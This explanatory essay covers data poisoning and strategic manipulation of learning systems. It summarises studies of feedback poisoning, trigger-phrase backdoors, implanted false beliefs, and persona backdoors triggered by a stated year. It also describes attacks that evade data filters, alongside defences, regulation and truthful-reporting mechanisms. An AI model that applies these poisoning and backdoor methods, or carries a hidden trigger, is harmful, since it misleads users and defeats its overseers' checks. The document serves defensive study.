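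The same method worked for false financial news, such as a report that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9% in one day. With 2,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 planted ones raised the model's preference for the false headlines from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the same 1,000 raised it from 32% to 73%. Five times as much honest feedback weakened the attack only a little, probably because very little of it concerned share prices or interest rates. Honest supervisors can outvote a liar when they all report on the same production line, but most of these ratings were on unrelated subjects such as recipes and essays.

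This experiment comes closest to testing insincere feedback from a user, but its setting favoured the attacker. Hilel and colleagues tested one small model with one training method, and simulated the honest users with data the model had already trained on. In the main test, the model chose between two statements, and that choice is easier to influence than what it writes in answer to an open question. Commercial developers may also filter their feedback, and few reveal how. The planted facts would reach all users because everyone shares the same weights, but the experiment did not involve a deployed product.

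Newer work suggests the training method matters. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used a different method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Corrupting a tenth of the pairs was meant to make the model express hostility to AI whenever the subject came up. The unwanted preference carried over only partly to new requests.

If an ordinary user of a large public chatbot cast 200 dishonest votes, they would be a tiny share of the feedback, and the developer might never train on them. The risk is greater when a company retrains its own assistant on staff ratings. If fifty employees cast 36 votes each and a plant manager casts 200, the manager supplies 10% of the total, the same share as in the wag experiment. The manager's votes may also be the only ones about that plant.

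### A few hundred documents, or a few hundred thousand comments

Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, before it becomes a chatbot. Anyone who publishes online might therefore influence a future model, which is how the protesters hope to spoil AI training data. A few false pages might seem irrelevant in data sets this large.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data that contained a particular trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise behaved normally, but the attack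 failed with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

This result is probably consistent with the earlier limits, which depended on the manipulator's share of the inputs. The trigger phrase appeared in no honest document, so the clean text contained no evidence against the false lesson. A claim that Paris is not the capital of France, by contrast, would have to compete with the many pages that contradict it. The study therefore shows how few documents can create a hidden reaction to a phrase, but not how few can change a belief. It also did not test whether the reaction survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened an attack.

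Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a study from July, came closer to beliefs. They first estimated how often a comment under a web article would end up in training data. About 3.4% of web pages had a comment section they could detect, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

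0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. To place 250 comments, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages, roughly 6,300 of which would accept a comment. The researchers tested this on stored copies of pages rather than live websites, which may block automated posting.

The researchers then trained small models on text that praised one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.001% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion weights favoured the praised brand in 63.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% without the text. After they trained the model to act as an assistant, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to about 2.

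Even this small share amounts to about 520,000 tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used. Since only 4% of posted comments reach the training data, someone would have to post about 270,000. An organised campaign could do that with automated accounts, but a single annoyed user could not do it by hand. If the required share stayed the same, a larger model trained on more text would require even more comments.

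### How deeply an implanted fact takes hold

People who control a model's training can change its beliefs much more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues further trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model already trained to act as an assistant, on 40,000 machine-written documents that all treated one false claim as true. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not keep bringing the claim up. They did this separately for 24 claims, ranging from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods.

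One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers checked whether the model used the higher figure when it wrote software for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, and in a separate test had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The model held to most of the plausible claims throughout these tests. When the researchers instead told the unmodified model to treat a claim as true, it often abandoned the claim when challenged.

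Planted claims that contradicted basic knowledge did not hold up in every context. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. In a smaller model, a statistical test of the model's internal activity could separate most of the planted claims from true statements, but not the most plausible ones.

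A claim about a plant's capacity belongs with the plausible claims. A language model's training data contains a great deal about gravity but probably nothing about how many units one factory can make in a day. The model's general knowledge therefore provides little evidence against a figure of 800, just as Cyberstride had no evidence against a false capacity in its list.

The change may also come suddenly. *Layer of Truth* (2025) followed models through continued training on false statements. Their answers stayed correct for long stretches and then switched quickly to the false version. An observer can see the simple capacity estimate drift, but monthly tests of a language model might show nothing wrong until the answer has already changed.

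An ordinary user can't start a training run. The closest case is a plant manager whose reports are among the internal documents a company uses to train its assistant. A manager couldn't write 40,000 reports by hand, but could have a language model write them, as Slocum and colleagues did with their training documents. Someone in the company would presumably notice thousands of extra reports from one plant. The experiment doesn't establish how many a company could overlook, or whether that many would be enough to change what the assistant believes.

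### Changes that spread beyond their subject

A manipulator may also change more than intended. In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, Schneier (2026) highlights a paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, in which researchers trained a model further on outdated bird names. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, and in one answer it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

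The same effect can hide an attack. The researchers wrote 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each detail was harmless on its own and none uniquely identified him, but a model trained on them adopted a Hitler persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. In another experiment, they trained a model only on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first *Terminator* film came out, it switched to the goals of that film's murderous robot.

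A filter that examines one record at a time would have trouble catching such data or a selective report, because no single record in either is suspicious. But the researchers chose all the material for this extra training, while a plant manager would contribute only part of a company's data. A manager would also find it hard to confine the effect to one plant. Reports written to make that plant look weak might lead the assistant to underestimate every plant, including those competing with it for new machines.

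## Which checks can catch or limit false inputs?

A filter that examines one record at a time misses false records that are misleading only in combination. A company can also check who sent a report, compare its figures with other measurements, limit how far one source can move the estimate, and undo a bad update later. A manager who deliberately runs the plant slowly can still get past most of these checks, because the low output is real.

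### Signed records and restricted access

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to keep a signed record of where their data came from. Anyone who changes a record signs the change. To sign a report, the manager's computer combines the figures with a secret key to produce a code. If anyone alters a single digit, the code no longer matches when head office checks it. The record is also append-only, so a correction is added as a new entry and the old one stays.

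At the European bank whose loan officers retyped customers' debts, such a record would have shown an auditor every change. If a plant must submit one signed report for every working day, a missing report also exposes selective reporting.

A signature proves who sent a figure and that nobody has changed it since, but a manager can still sign a false figure. The NSA guidance likewise says that signed labels on media files do not by themselves show whether the content is "true".

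Restricting access keeps strangers out, but the plant manager needs access to send reports. Head office could have someone else enter the count, such as a clerk at the warehouse that receives the goods. A service open to the public has fewer options. NIST describes attackers who sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would let their later malicious messages through.

Data collected from a list of web addresses have a similar weakness, because someone else can buy an address after it expires. According to the NSA guidance, buying enough expired addresses to poison one large image collection could cost as little as $60. The collection's curators can prevent this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, so that users can discard any file that has changed.

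### Comparing reports with independent measurements

Once head office knows who sent a figure, it can check whether the figure agrees with other evidence. Suppose one of its engineers has found that a plant uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a day for lighting and heating, plus 5 kWh for each unit it makes:

expected electricity = 1,000 + 5 × reported output

Actual use typically differs from this by about 150 kWh a day. The plant can make 1,000 units.

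| What the manager does | Units made | Units reported | Expected electricity (kWh) | Metered electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Sends a false report | 1,000 | 800 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Runs the plant slowly | 800 | 800 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The false report leaves a gap of 1,000 kWh, almost seven times the typical error, so head office can detect it the same day. A smaller lie takes longer to detect. If the manager reports 980 kWh, the gap is only 100 kWh, which could easily be chance. Over 25 days, chance errors largely cancel out, and the typical error in the average falls to 150/√25 = 30 kWh. If the manager repeats the lie each day, the average gap is still 100 kWh, so head office can detect it within about a month.

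Delivery records provide another check. Suppose the plant starts a month of 20 working days with 3,000 units in its warehouse and reports making 800 a day, or 16,000 in all. It would then have 19,000 units to deliver that month. If customers sign for 19,500, at least one of these figures is wrong.

These comparisons work only if the manager has not influenced the standard. If the program had calculated electricity use per unit from the plant's own reports, and the manager had reported 800 units from the start, the program would have arrived at 6.25 kWh instead of 5. A reading of 6,000 kWh would then look normal, just as Cyberstride's plausibility test would have accepted a plant that had always run slowly. NIST describes the same problem in programs that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these programs on recent data because a plant's normal readings drift.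 An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and the program will then miss the real attack.

If a manager runs the plant slowly, comparing its records won't reveal the deception, because the plant really did make 800 units, use 5,000 kWh and deliver fewer goods. An unannounced test still can. If an inspector arrives without warning, runs the line at full speed for a day and gets 1,000 units, the plant's capacity is at least 1,000, whatever its records suggest. A result of 800 wouldn't prove that the plant can make only 800, because the crew may have worked slowly or the manager may have disabled a machine.

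Collusion can defeat the other comparisons too. A manager who recruits the meter reader and a customer's clerk can make all the false figures agree. A group of three is realistic, since the Soviet frauds that reached trial involved three defendants on average. Head office therefore gets more protection from one measurement by someone with no stake in the plant than from several by the manager's colleagues.

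### Robust estimates and a cap on each source

Head office can also limit the weight of reports that pass these comparisons. When several people report on the same plant, using the median reduces the influence of a minority. Head office may instead use regression, fitting a formula to records from many plants to estimate capacity from characteristics such as the number and age of the machines. Several methods try to protect regression by ignoring records that fit badly. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly fits the formula to the records closest to it and leaves out the rest.

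These methods did poorly against careful attackers in tests reported in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026). The tests used data on loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, and the attacker could make false records look more like honest ones by accepting less damage. Even when the attacker did not try to hide the false records, some defences helped only while those records made up less than about 15% of the data. Above that share, these defences made predictions worse than having no defence.

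Most of the defences made predictions worse than they would have been with no defence when the attacks were best concealed. Those attacks also did the least damage, so the defences had little to correct and were probably discarding useful, legitimate records.

Enough false records can pull the formula towards them, so that the honest records start to look like outliers. In one artificial example, TRIM began to fail when about 24% of the records were false, although the researchers had given it the exact number to remove. Their own method, BayesClean, rejects records that fall outside the range the model considers plausible. It beat most of the other methods when more than 20% to 30% of the data were false. A method that used a small set of trusted records also did well, except on house prices. The attacker did not know which defence was in use, so attacks designed against a particular defence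 could do more damage.

A company can also cap how much any one person contributes. In the earlier example of staff ratings, fifty employees cast 36 votes each and a plant manager cast 200, or 10% of the total. If the company counts at most 36 votes per person, the manager's share falls to 36/1,836, or about 2%. But if the manager recruits five of the employees, the six of them control about 12%, more than the manager had alone without the cap.

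A stronger version splits the data into separate groups, trains a model on each and takes the majority vote of the models. NIST lists this method among defences with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose 51 models vote on whether a type of machine needs replacing, and 40 vote yes. If the company puts all of one person's records in the same group, each liar can change at most one vote. Reversing the result takes 15 changed votes, so 14 liars cannot do it, however extreme their figures. The disadvantage is that each model learns from only about a fiftieth of the data.

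Both methods count people, so they fail against someone who can recruit colleagues or invent accounts. They also need several people who know about the same thing. If only one manager reports on a plant, a strict cap on that manager's influence mostly prevents the program from learning about the plant.

### Learning from people with nothing to gain

A program could also learn only from people who had no reason to alter their inputs. According to the 2020 paper on the strategic perceptron, though, a classifier may have no useful source of unmanipulated data. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) uses the people whom the classifier rejects as that source.

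Suppose a loan is worth £100 to each applicant, and faking a higher credit score costs £10 a point. Nobody will fake more than 10 points, so a lender who wants to accept everyone with a true score of at least 50 can set the pass mark at 60. An applicant with a true score of 53 spends £70 to fake seven points and gets the loan. An applicant with a true score of 45 would have to spend £150, so they don't fake their score and are rejected. The lender can't tell whether an accepted applicant with a score of 60 has a true score of 53 or 60, but every rejected applicant's score is true.

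The lender still has to find out whether the score uses the right mix of income, debts and other features. In Balcan and Beyhaghi's program, an expert assesses only rejected applicants who were fairly close to the cutoff. If the expert finds that one deserved a loan, the program adjusts the weight it gives each feature. It makes no adjustment for people it accepted by mistake. In the paper's model this loses no information, because each mistaken acceptance has a mirror image among the rejections that would lead to the same adjustment.

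The number of expert assessments grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and to the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% therefore only about doubles the number of assessments. The method also tolerates a small share of cases that do not fit the best possible rule.

The same reasoning could help head office deal with managers who run their plants slowly. Suppose it buys a new machine for any plant whose capacity appears to be 800 units a day or less, and a manager would give up at most 100 units of output a day to get one. Managers whose plants can make between 800 and 900 will slow them to 800. The manager of a plant that can make 1,000 would have to give up 200 to qualify, so that plant runs normally and doesn't get a machine. Head office can then trust the refused plant's figures.

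But if managers only have to type a number, they can lie without effort or expense. Every manager then types 800, and head office refuses nobody and has no honest figures to learn from. The method therefore depends on manipulation taking effort or money, so it suits staged events better than false reports.

It also assumes that people know the rule, that the program knows what they give up by manipulating their data, and that they care only about the decision in their own case. Someone like Henderson, who distrusted Multivac's data and so altered them, would still have a reason to change the record after a refusal.

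*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates how people would alter their inputs and gives the model these altered examples before it makes its predictions. This improved predictions in the paper's tests, while an ordinary model became less accurate as the share of manipulated inputs rose. A company using this approach would still need a good idea of what people could fake and how much effort or money that would take.

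### Should the decision rule be secret?

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that secrecy can backfire, even though managers might seem less able to aim for the 800 limit for a new machine if they didn't know it. In their model, people cannot see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as college applicants may know previous years' cut-off scores. They respond to an average of the earlier rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, with γ between 0 and 1.

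In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or about ten if γ is 0.9. The program may already have found the right rule, but people keep responding to the old rules until their memory of those rules fades. In other cases, the factor depends on how many true profiles people can alter to look the same.

Secrecy also makes the records of rejected people less reliable. Suppose head office secretly lowers its limit from 800 to 700. A manager whose plant can make 850 still slows it to 800, and head office refuses the machine. The plant's record is now false, but its manager would have had no reason to slow it down if the rule had been open.

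These results are worst-case guarantees that assume people learn the old rules. They do not show that every secret rule does harm, and they are not evidence against surprise inspections. Head office can announce that inspectors will run the line at full speed but keep the date secret.

When the rule is hidden, Shao and colleagues propose changing it less often. Their program keeps the same rule until it has made a fixed number of mistakes (12 when γ is 0.9). By then, older rules make up less than a third of the average that people respond to.

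### Testing an update before it takes effect

Waiting also gives a company time to test what the program has learned. The NSA guidance calls for verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. One method that NIST describes, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), adds each new example to the training data and excludes it if the model becomes less accurate. To measure that accuracy, the company needs some trusted cases, such as the results of surprise inspections.

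An average over all those cases can hide a serious error about one plant. Suppose head office has 200 trusted records, ten from each of 20 plants, and an update lowers the estimate for one plant by 20%. The average error rises by only one percentage point, which could be mistaken for normal variation. A separate result for each plant would show the 20% error.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, make a similar argument about attacks aimed at particular predictions. These attacks leave no trace in the overall pattern of the data, so the paper advises defenders to find and protect the cases that are easiest to corrupt.

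Testing the updated model also helps, because checks on the data can fail completely. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026, *Phantom Transfer*) designed an attack that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including one that used another model to paraphrase every example. Filtering failed even when the defender knew exactly how the attacker had planted the false data. They recommend also checking the model's internal workings and auditing it after training.

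*SoK* (2025), a review that reran defences against hidden triggers in image classifiers, found that most were fragile on large datasets, even when little of the data was poisoned. Many also made the model noticeably less accurate when there was no attack.

A manager can get false inputs past a filter by changing them gradually. A limit of 2% a month would still let a plant's estimate fall from 1,000 to 785 in a year. The rule of thumb in the NSA guidance could also miss this decline, because it treats slow changes as more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. Comparing each new estimate with the last inspected value, as well as with last month's estimate, would expose the total change.

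Predictable timing helps the manipulator too. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, and AI developers train on them. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that attackers could corrupt up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing pages just before they are copied, leaving editors no time to correct them. The guidance suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for review. A company that retrains its program on the last day of every month could vary the date.

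Trusted data also become outdated. If a plant installs better machines, a correct update will disagree with last year's inspection and may fail the test. Head office then needs a new inspection before it can tell whether to accept the update.

### Removing a bad source's influence

Some false inputs will still get through, so the company needs a way to undo their effects. The simplest way is to restore an earlier version of the world model. In the earlier example, a false report of zero lowered the capacity estimate from 1,000 to 900. After 20 honest reports of 1,000, the estimate would be back up to about 988. Restoring the version from before the false report would also erase the updates from the 20 honest ones. If head office has kept every report, it can instead rerun the update rule without the false one. Beer's original plan to discard Cyberstride's data would have made rerunning the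 rule impossible.

Removing one source from a large neural network is harder because every example affects many weights at once. Retraining without the source works but takes a lot of computation. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, tested a method that needs less computation on models that summarise documents. It estimates how strongly each training example affects the model's results on about 1,000 trusted documents. It then checks the most influential examples for signs such as factual errors or an unexpected change of tone, and reverses the training step for those that look false.

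On average, this restored 85.3% of the behaviour that the attack had changed, using between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. The researchers also adapted their attacks to the defence, for example by using false examples with only moderate influence or spreading them across several batches. The defence still restored 78% to 82%.

When the program flagged an example as false, it was right 85% to 92% of the time. So roughly one flagged example in ten was true, and a company that treated every flag as proof of lying would accuse innocent people.

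If users notice the bad conclusion first, investigators can use poison forensics, which NIST describes, to trace it to the training examples responsible. With a signed record, the company could then find out who supplied those examples and check that person's other contributions.

People can also manipulate the system by deleting records. In the radon survey, removing seven true records was enough to reverse a decision. The company should log and sign each removal, keep the excluded record, and not let anyone who gains from the result decide what to remove. Correcting the model does not undo decisions people have already made, such as sending a new machine to the wrong plant.

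### What official texts require and advise

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, including those used to decide on university admissions or creditworthiness, to be accurate, robust and secure. A program that only estimates a plant's capacity would probably not count as high-risk, but one that evaluates the plant's employees might.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The ratchet effect is arguably an example of this risk, since a capacity estimate raises the manager's target, which changes how the manager runs the plant. The article also requires, where appropriate, cybersecurity measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

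The EU AI Act's provisions on errors and cybersecurity don't fit a dishonest plant manager well. The cybersecurity paragraph is about "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but the manager is an authorised user who may not need to exploit a software flaw. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the preceding paragraph, on errors and faults, as covering unintentional causes. They also point out that it requires both technical and organisational measures, while the cybersecurity paragraph mentions only technical ones. Yet the best protection against a dishonest manager is largely organisational, such as surprise inspections and having someone else count the goods. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to take organisational measures to ensure they follow the provider's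 instructions.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as machinery. Even then, as Nolte and colleagues explain, the Act allows some risk to remain.

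The American documents are advisory. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and recommends access controls, data checks and records of the data's origin. Most practices in the NSA guidance, such as encryption and secure storage, protect data from tampering or theft, so they would not stop a manager who sends false figures through the proper channel.

### Which safeguards work against which inputs

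Checks that look for disagreement between records don't catch slow running, because the records all agree. Checks that rely on people acting independently fail when those people collude.

| Safeguard | False report | Staged event | Selective report | Insincere feedback | Several people colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Shows who sent it | No help | Shows missing days | Shows who gave it | Shows who signed |
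| Independent measurements | Usually catch it | **Miss it** | Usually catch it | No help | **Fail if the measurers join in** |
| Surprise test at full speed | Catches understated capacity | Catches it if the crew cooperates | Catches understated capacity | No help | **Fails if the crew works slowly** |
| Robust estimate and cap on each source | Limit it if others report on the same plant | **Miss it** | Limit it if others report on the same plant | Limit one person's votes | **Weaken as the group grows** |
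| Learning from people the rule rejects | Works only if lying is costly | Works if staging costs more than it gains | Works only if omission is costly | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |
| Testing updates on trusted data | Catches large errors in tested cases | Works if the trusted data include a full-speed test | Catches large errors in tested cases | Catches large errors in tested cases | **Fails if the group supplied the trusted data** |
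| Removing a source's influence | Works once someone finds it | Works once someone finds it | Cannot restore missing records | Works once someone finds it | Must find every member |

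## Can people be given reasons to report truthfully?

The checks in the previous section catch or dilute false inputs from people who still gain by sending them. Head office could instead adopt a rule for using reports, or paying for them, under which nobody gains by lying. Economists call such a rule a truthful mechanism. Whether one exists depends on what the person reporting wants, and on whether anyone can later compare the report with results.

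### Why a vague report can be more honest than an exact one

Suppose a new plant could have any capacity from 0 to 1,000 units a day, and head office considers every figure equally likely. Only the plant's manager knows the true capacity. Head office allocates raw materials according to its estimate, so the manager wants that estimate to be 100 units above the truth. The manager's report is cheap talk, meaning that the manager can report any figure without penalty and nobody can check it.

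Head office can't trust an exact figure. If it believed every report, a manager with a capacity of 500 would report 600, and if it subtracted 100 to correct for this, the manager would report 700. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a vaguer report can still carry information.

Suppose the manager says only "low" or "high", and switches from one to the other at some cut-off t. Write capacities as fractions of 1,000, so that the gap between what the two sides want is b = 0.1. When head office hears "low", its best estimate is the middle of the lower range, t/2. When it hears "high", its best estimate is (1 + t)/2. A manager exactly at the cut-off wants an estimate of t + b and has to be indifferent between the two messages, so t + b lies halfway between the two estimates:

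t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = 1/4 + t/2

t = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3, or 300 units, and head office estimates 150 if the manager says "low" and 650 if the manager says "high". A manager whose plant can make 200 units would like an estimate of 300. Saying "low" misses that by 150 and saying "high" misses it by 350, so the manager, who wants to exaggerate only a little, truthfully says "low".

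The two messages reduce the standard deviation of head office's error from 289 units to 176. More messages would reduce it further, but the manager would misuse them. Honest communication with n messages requires 2b × n(n − 1) to be less than 1, which allows at most two messages when b is 0.1 and seven when it is 0.01. Once b reaches 1/4, the cut-off falls to zero, so every manager says "high" and head office learns nothing. If the manager wants the estimate to be too low, the same reasoning applies in reverse, and a gap of 100 units puts the cut-off at 700.

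Aryal and colleagues apply this reasoning to a user who reports a private dataset, such as records of loan applicants, to a learner. When the learner's model has a single adjustable number, the value that best fits the true data corresponds to the plant's capacity. If the learner initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, reports can influence the learner only when b is below 1/4. With b = 0.1, even if the user sends thousands of records, the learner can infer only whether the value is low or high.

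The manager gains nothing on average from wanting to exaggerate. Head office estimates capacity at 150 three times in ten and at 650 seven times in ten, which averages 500, the true average. Both sides would do better if the manager could credibly promise to report exactly. They may also do worse than the best outcome the formula allows. If head office ignores all reports, the manager has no reason to make them informative, and head office is then right to ignore them. The model assumes that head office knows how far the manager wants to shift the estimate, which is hard to know about a stranger.

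### When the report covers more than one quantity

Now suppose the manager runs two plants and wants both estimates to be 100 too high, and head office has no reason to expect either plant to be larger. The manager still has a reason to say truthfully which one is, because both sides want the difference between the plants estimated correctly, even though they disagree about the total. Saying "plant A" raises the estimate for A and lowers the estimate for B by the same amount, which the manager prefers only if A really is larger.

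Aryal and colleagues prove more generally that reports about several quantities can influence the learner, however large b is, if the learner's initial beliefs are spread equally in every direction around their average. If the total and the difference are statistically independent, the manager can reveal the difference exactly and stay vague only about the total. Without such structure, finding the user's best report can be computationally intractable.

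They also simulated reports, without human users, on four real datasets with two kinds of model. With no noise in the learning process, strategic reporting did better on average than uninformative reporting in all eight combinations of dataset and model. But in seven of the eight, the gain's variation between trials was larger than the average gain.

Cheap talk can also stay honest when a report has a second consequence that pushes the other way. In the model in *Strategic Communication for Capacity Alignment with Pricing in a Supply Chain*, a retailer tells a manufacturer how much demand to expect. A high forecast encourages the manufacturer to build more capacity, but also to charge more. The retailer can share its forecast truthfully only if the manufacturer has set neither capacity nor price yet. Head office could create a similar trade-off by using a manager's reported capacity to set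 both the plant's target and its supply of materials. A manager who understated capacity would then get an easier target but fewer materials.

### A bonus for keeping a promise

A report that predicts something can be checked later. In 1971 the Soviet government began using a bonus scheme that let managers choose their own targets. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, set out how it worked in 1976. The planner first gives the plant a tentative target and a tentative bonus. The manager then promises a higher or lower output, which changes the planned bonus. At the end of the year, the planner compares actual output with the promise:

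planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (promise − tentative target)

final bonus = planned bonus + α × (output − promise), if output is at or above the promise

final bonus = planned bonus − γ × (promise − output), if output is below it

For honesty to pay, β has to be larger than α and smaller than γ. Suppose the tentative target is 80 units, the plant can make 100, and the rates are β = 0.4, α = 0.2 and γ = 0.6. Leaving out the tentative bonus, which is the same in every case, a manager who runs the plant at full capacity earns:

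| Promise | For the promise | For the difference between output and promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 120 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | −0.6 × 20 = −12 | 4 |

Below 100, each extra unit promised earns the manager 0.4 but forfeits the 0.2 it would have earned as surplus. Above 100, each extra unit still earns 0.4 but costs 0.6 in penalties. The scheme also discourages running slowly, since a manager who promises 80 and makes only 80 earns nothing.

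The manager usually doesn't know exactly what the plant will make, so the best promise is one the plant will meet with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α). With these rates that is 0.2/0.4, or one half. A planner who needs a more dependable figure can raise the penalty rate γ to 1.0, and the manager will then choose a promise the plant will meet three times in four. Managers who dislike risk will promise less.

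The scheme fails if the planner uses this year's promise as next year's tentative target. A manager who honestly promises 100 in both years earns 8 in the first and nothing in the second, because the target has risen to 100. A manager who promises 80 in the first year and 100 in the second earns 4 and then 8. Each extra unit promised this year adds a net 0.2 to this year's earnings and takes 0.4 from next year's. The ratchet effect therefore applies to promises as well as output.

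Weitzman acknowledged the problem but left it out of his formal analysis, which assumes that managers consider only the current year. The Soviet rules were meant to fix targets and rates for five years, which he thought would make the problem much less serious. But if planners set the next five-year target from the last promise, the temptation to promise too little moves to the fifth year. Promising 80 that year costs the manager 4 and protects a bonus of 8 a year under the next plan. *The Socialist Economic System*, a set of lecture slides, attributes the scheme's failure in practice to the ratchet effect. It adds that a similar scheme worked at IBM, where managers could take their skills to other employers, but gives no figures for either case.

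Collusion also defeats the scheme, which depends on accurate measurement of results. If the manager promises 120, makes 100 and persuades a warehouse clerk to record 120, the bonus is 16, twice what the manager would earn by reporting honestly.

Store managers at Zara inflated their requests for scarce stock, and researchers who worked with the company suggested that it might eventually reward accurate forecasts. The same difficulty would arise with such a reward. A store can't sell more than it receives, so low sales could mean that the manager overestimated demand or that the warehouse sent too little.

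### Medians and regression without payments

People who want the result to be close to their own figure don't need a bonus to report truthfully if the system uses the median. Suppose three managers tell head office what their common daily target should be, and they would prefer 700, 900 and 1,000. If head office uses the mean, the target is 867, and the first manager could lower it to 700 by reporting 200. If it uses the median, the target is 900, which is what the second manager wants. The first manager can only raise it by lying, and the third can only lower it, so nobody gains by lying. Because the median resists extreme values, it also removes the reward for reporting them.

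According to *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (2020), Hervé Moulin proved that every truthful rule of this kind that treats everyone alike takes the median of the reports and some fixed numbers. These fixed numbers, called phantoms, count as extra reports. If two people choosing a figure between 0 and 1,000 reported 200 and 900, and the phantoms were 0, 500 and 1,000, the median of all five numbers would be 500. Without the phantoms, the rule would have to choose one of the two reports or take their average, which would give people a reason to exaggerate.

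Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, extended the idea to regression. Suppose head office fits a formula that predicts capacity from the age of a plant's machines, and each manager wants the prediction for their own plant to be close to their own figure. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors, so a report pulls harder on the formula the further it is from the prediction, and a manager can gain by exaggerating. If head office minimises the sum of absolute errors instead, a report pulls equally hard at any distance, so a manager who wants a lower prediction gains nothing by reporting a figure below their true one. Dekel and colleagues prove that this rule, with a fixed way of breaking ties, is truthful even for groups, meaning that if a lie by several people helps one of them, it hurts another.

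*Strategic behavior in regressions* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants reported private figures to an authority that used regression to infer the true values. Participants misreported more when the authority used ordinary regression than when it fitted a line based on medians.

Truthful rules fit the data less well, and Huang and colleagues worked out how much less in the worst case. Suppose five of ten people report 900, the other five report 1,000, and the median rule settles the tie at 900. The squared errors add up to 5 × 100² = 50,000, twice the 10 × 50² = 25,000 for the mean of 950. Twice is the worst possible for a single number. For a formula with d adjustable numbers, the best guarantee is a factor of d + 1, or three for a straight line. Earlier guarantees got worse as the number of people grew.

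A lottery can reduce the loss of accuracy. To fit a straight line, the program picks one person at random, with odds that depend only on public facts about everyone, and draws the line exactly through that person's report. Within that constraint, it uses ordinary regression to fit the line as closely as it can to the other reports. The selected person already has a perfect result, and the others have limited influence. This lowers the worst-case factor from three to 1.5, provided that people mind errors in proportion to their size. If they mind the square of the error, randomising does not improve the guarantee.

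All these rules get people to report the result they want, which may differ from what they know. A manager who knows that the plant can make 1,000 but wants an estimate of 800 will report 800, which counts as truthful under these rules. Ten managers who all want low targets can each report truthfully in this sense and still mislead head office.

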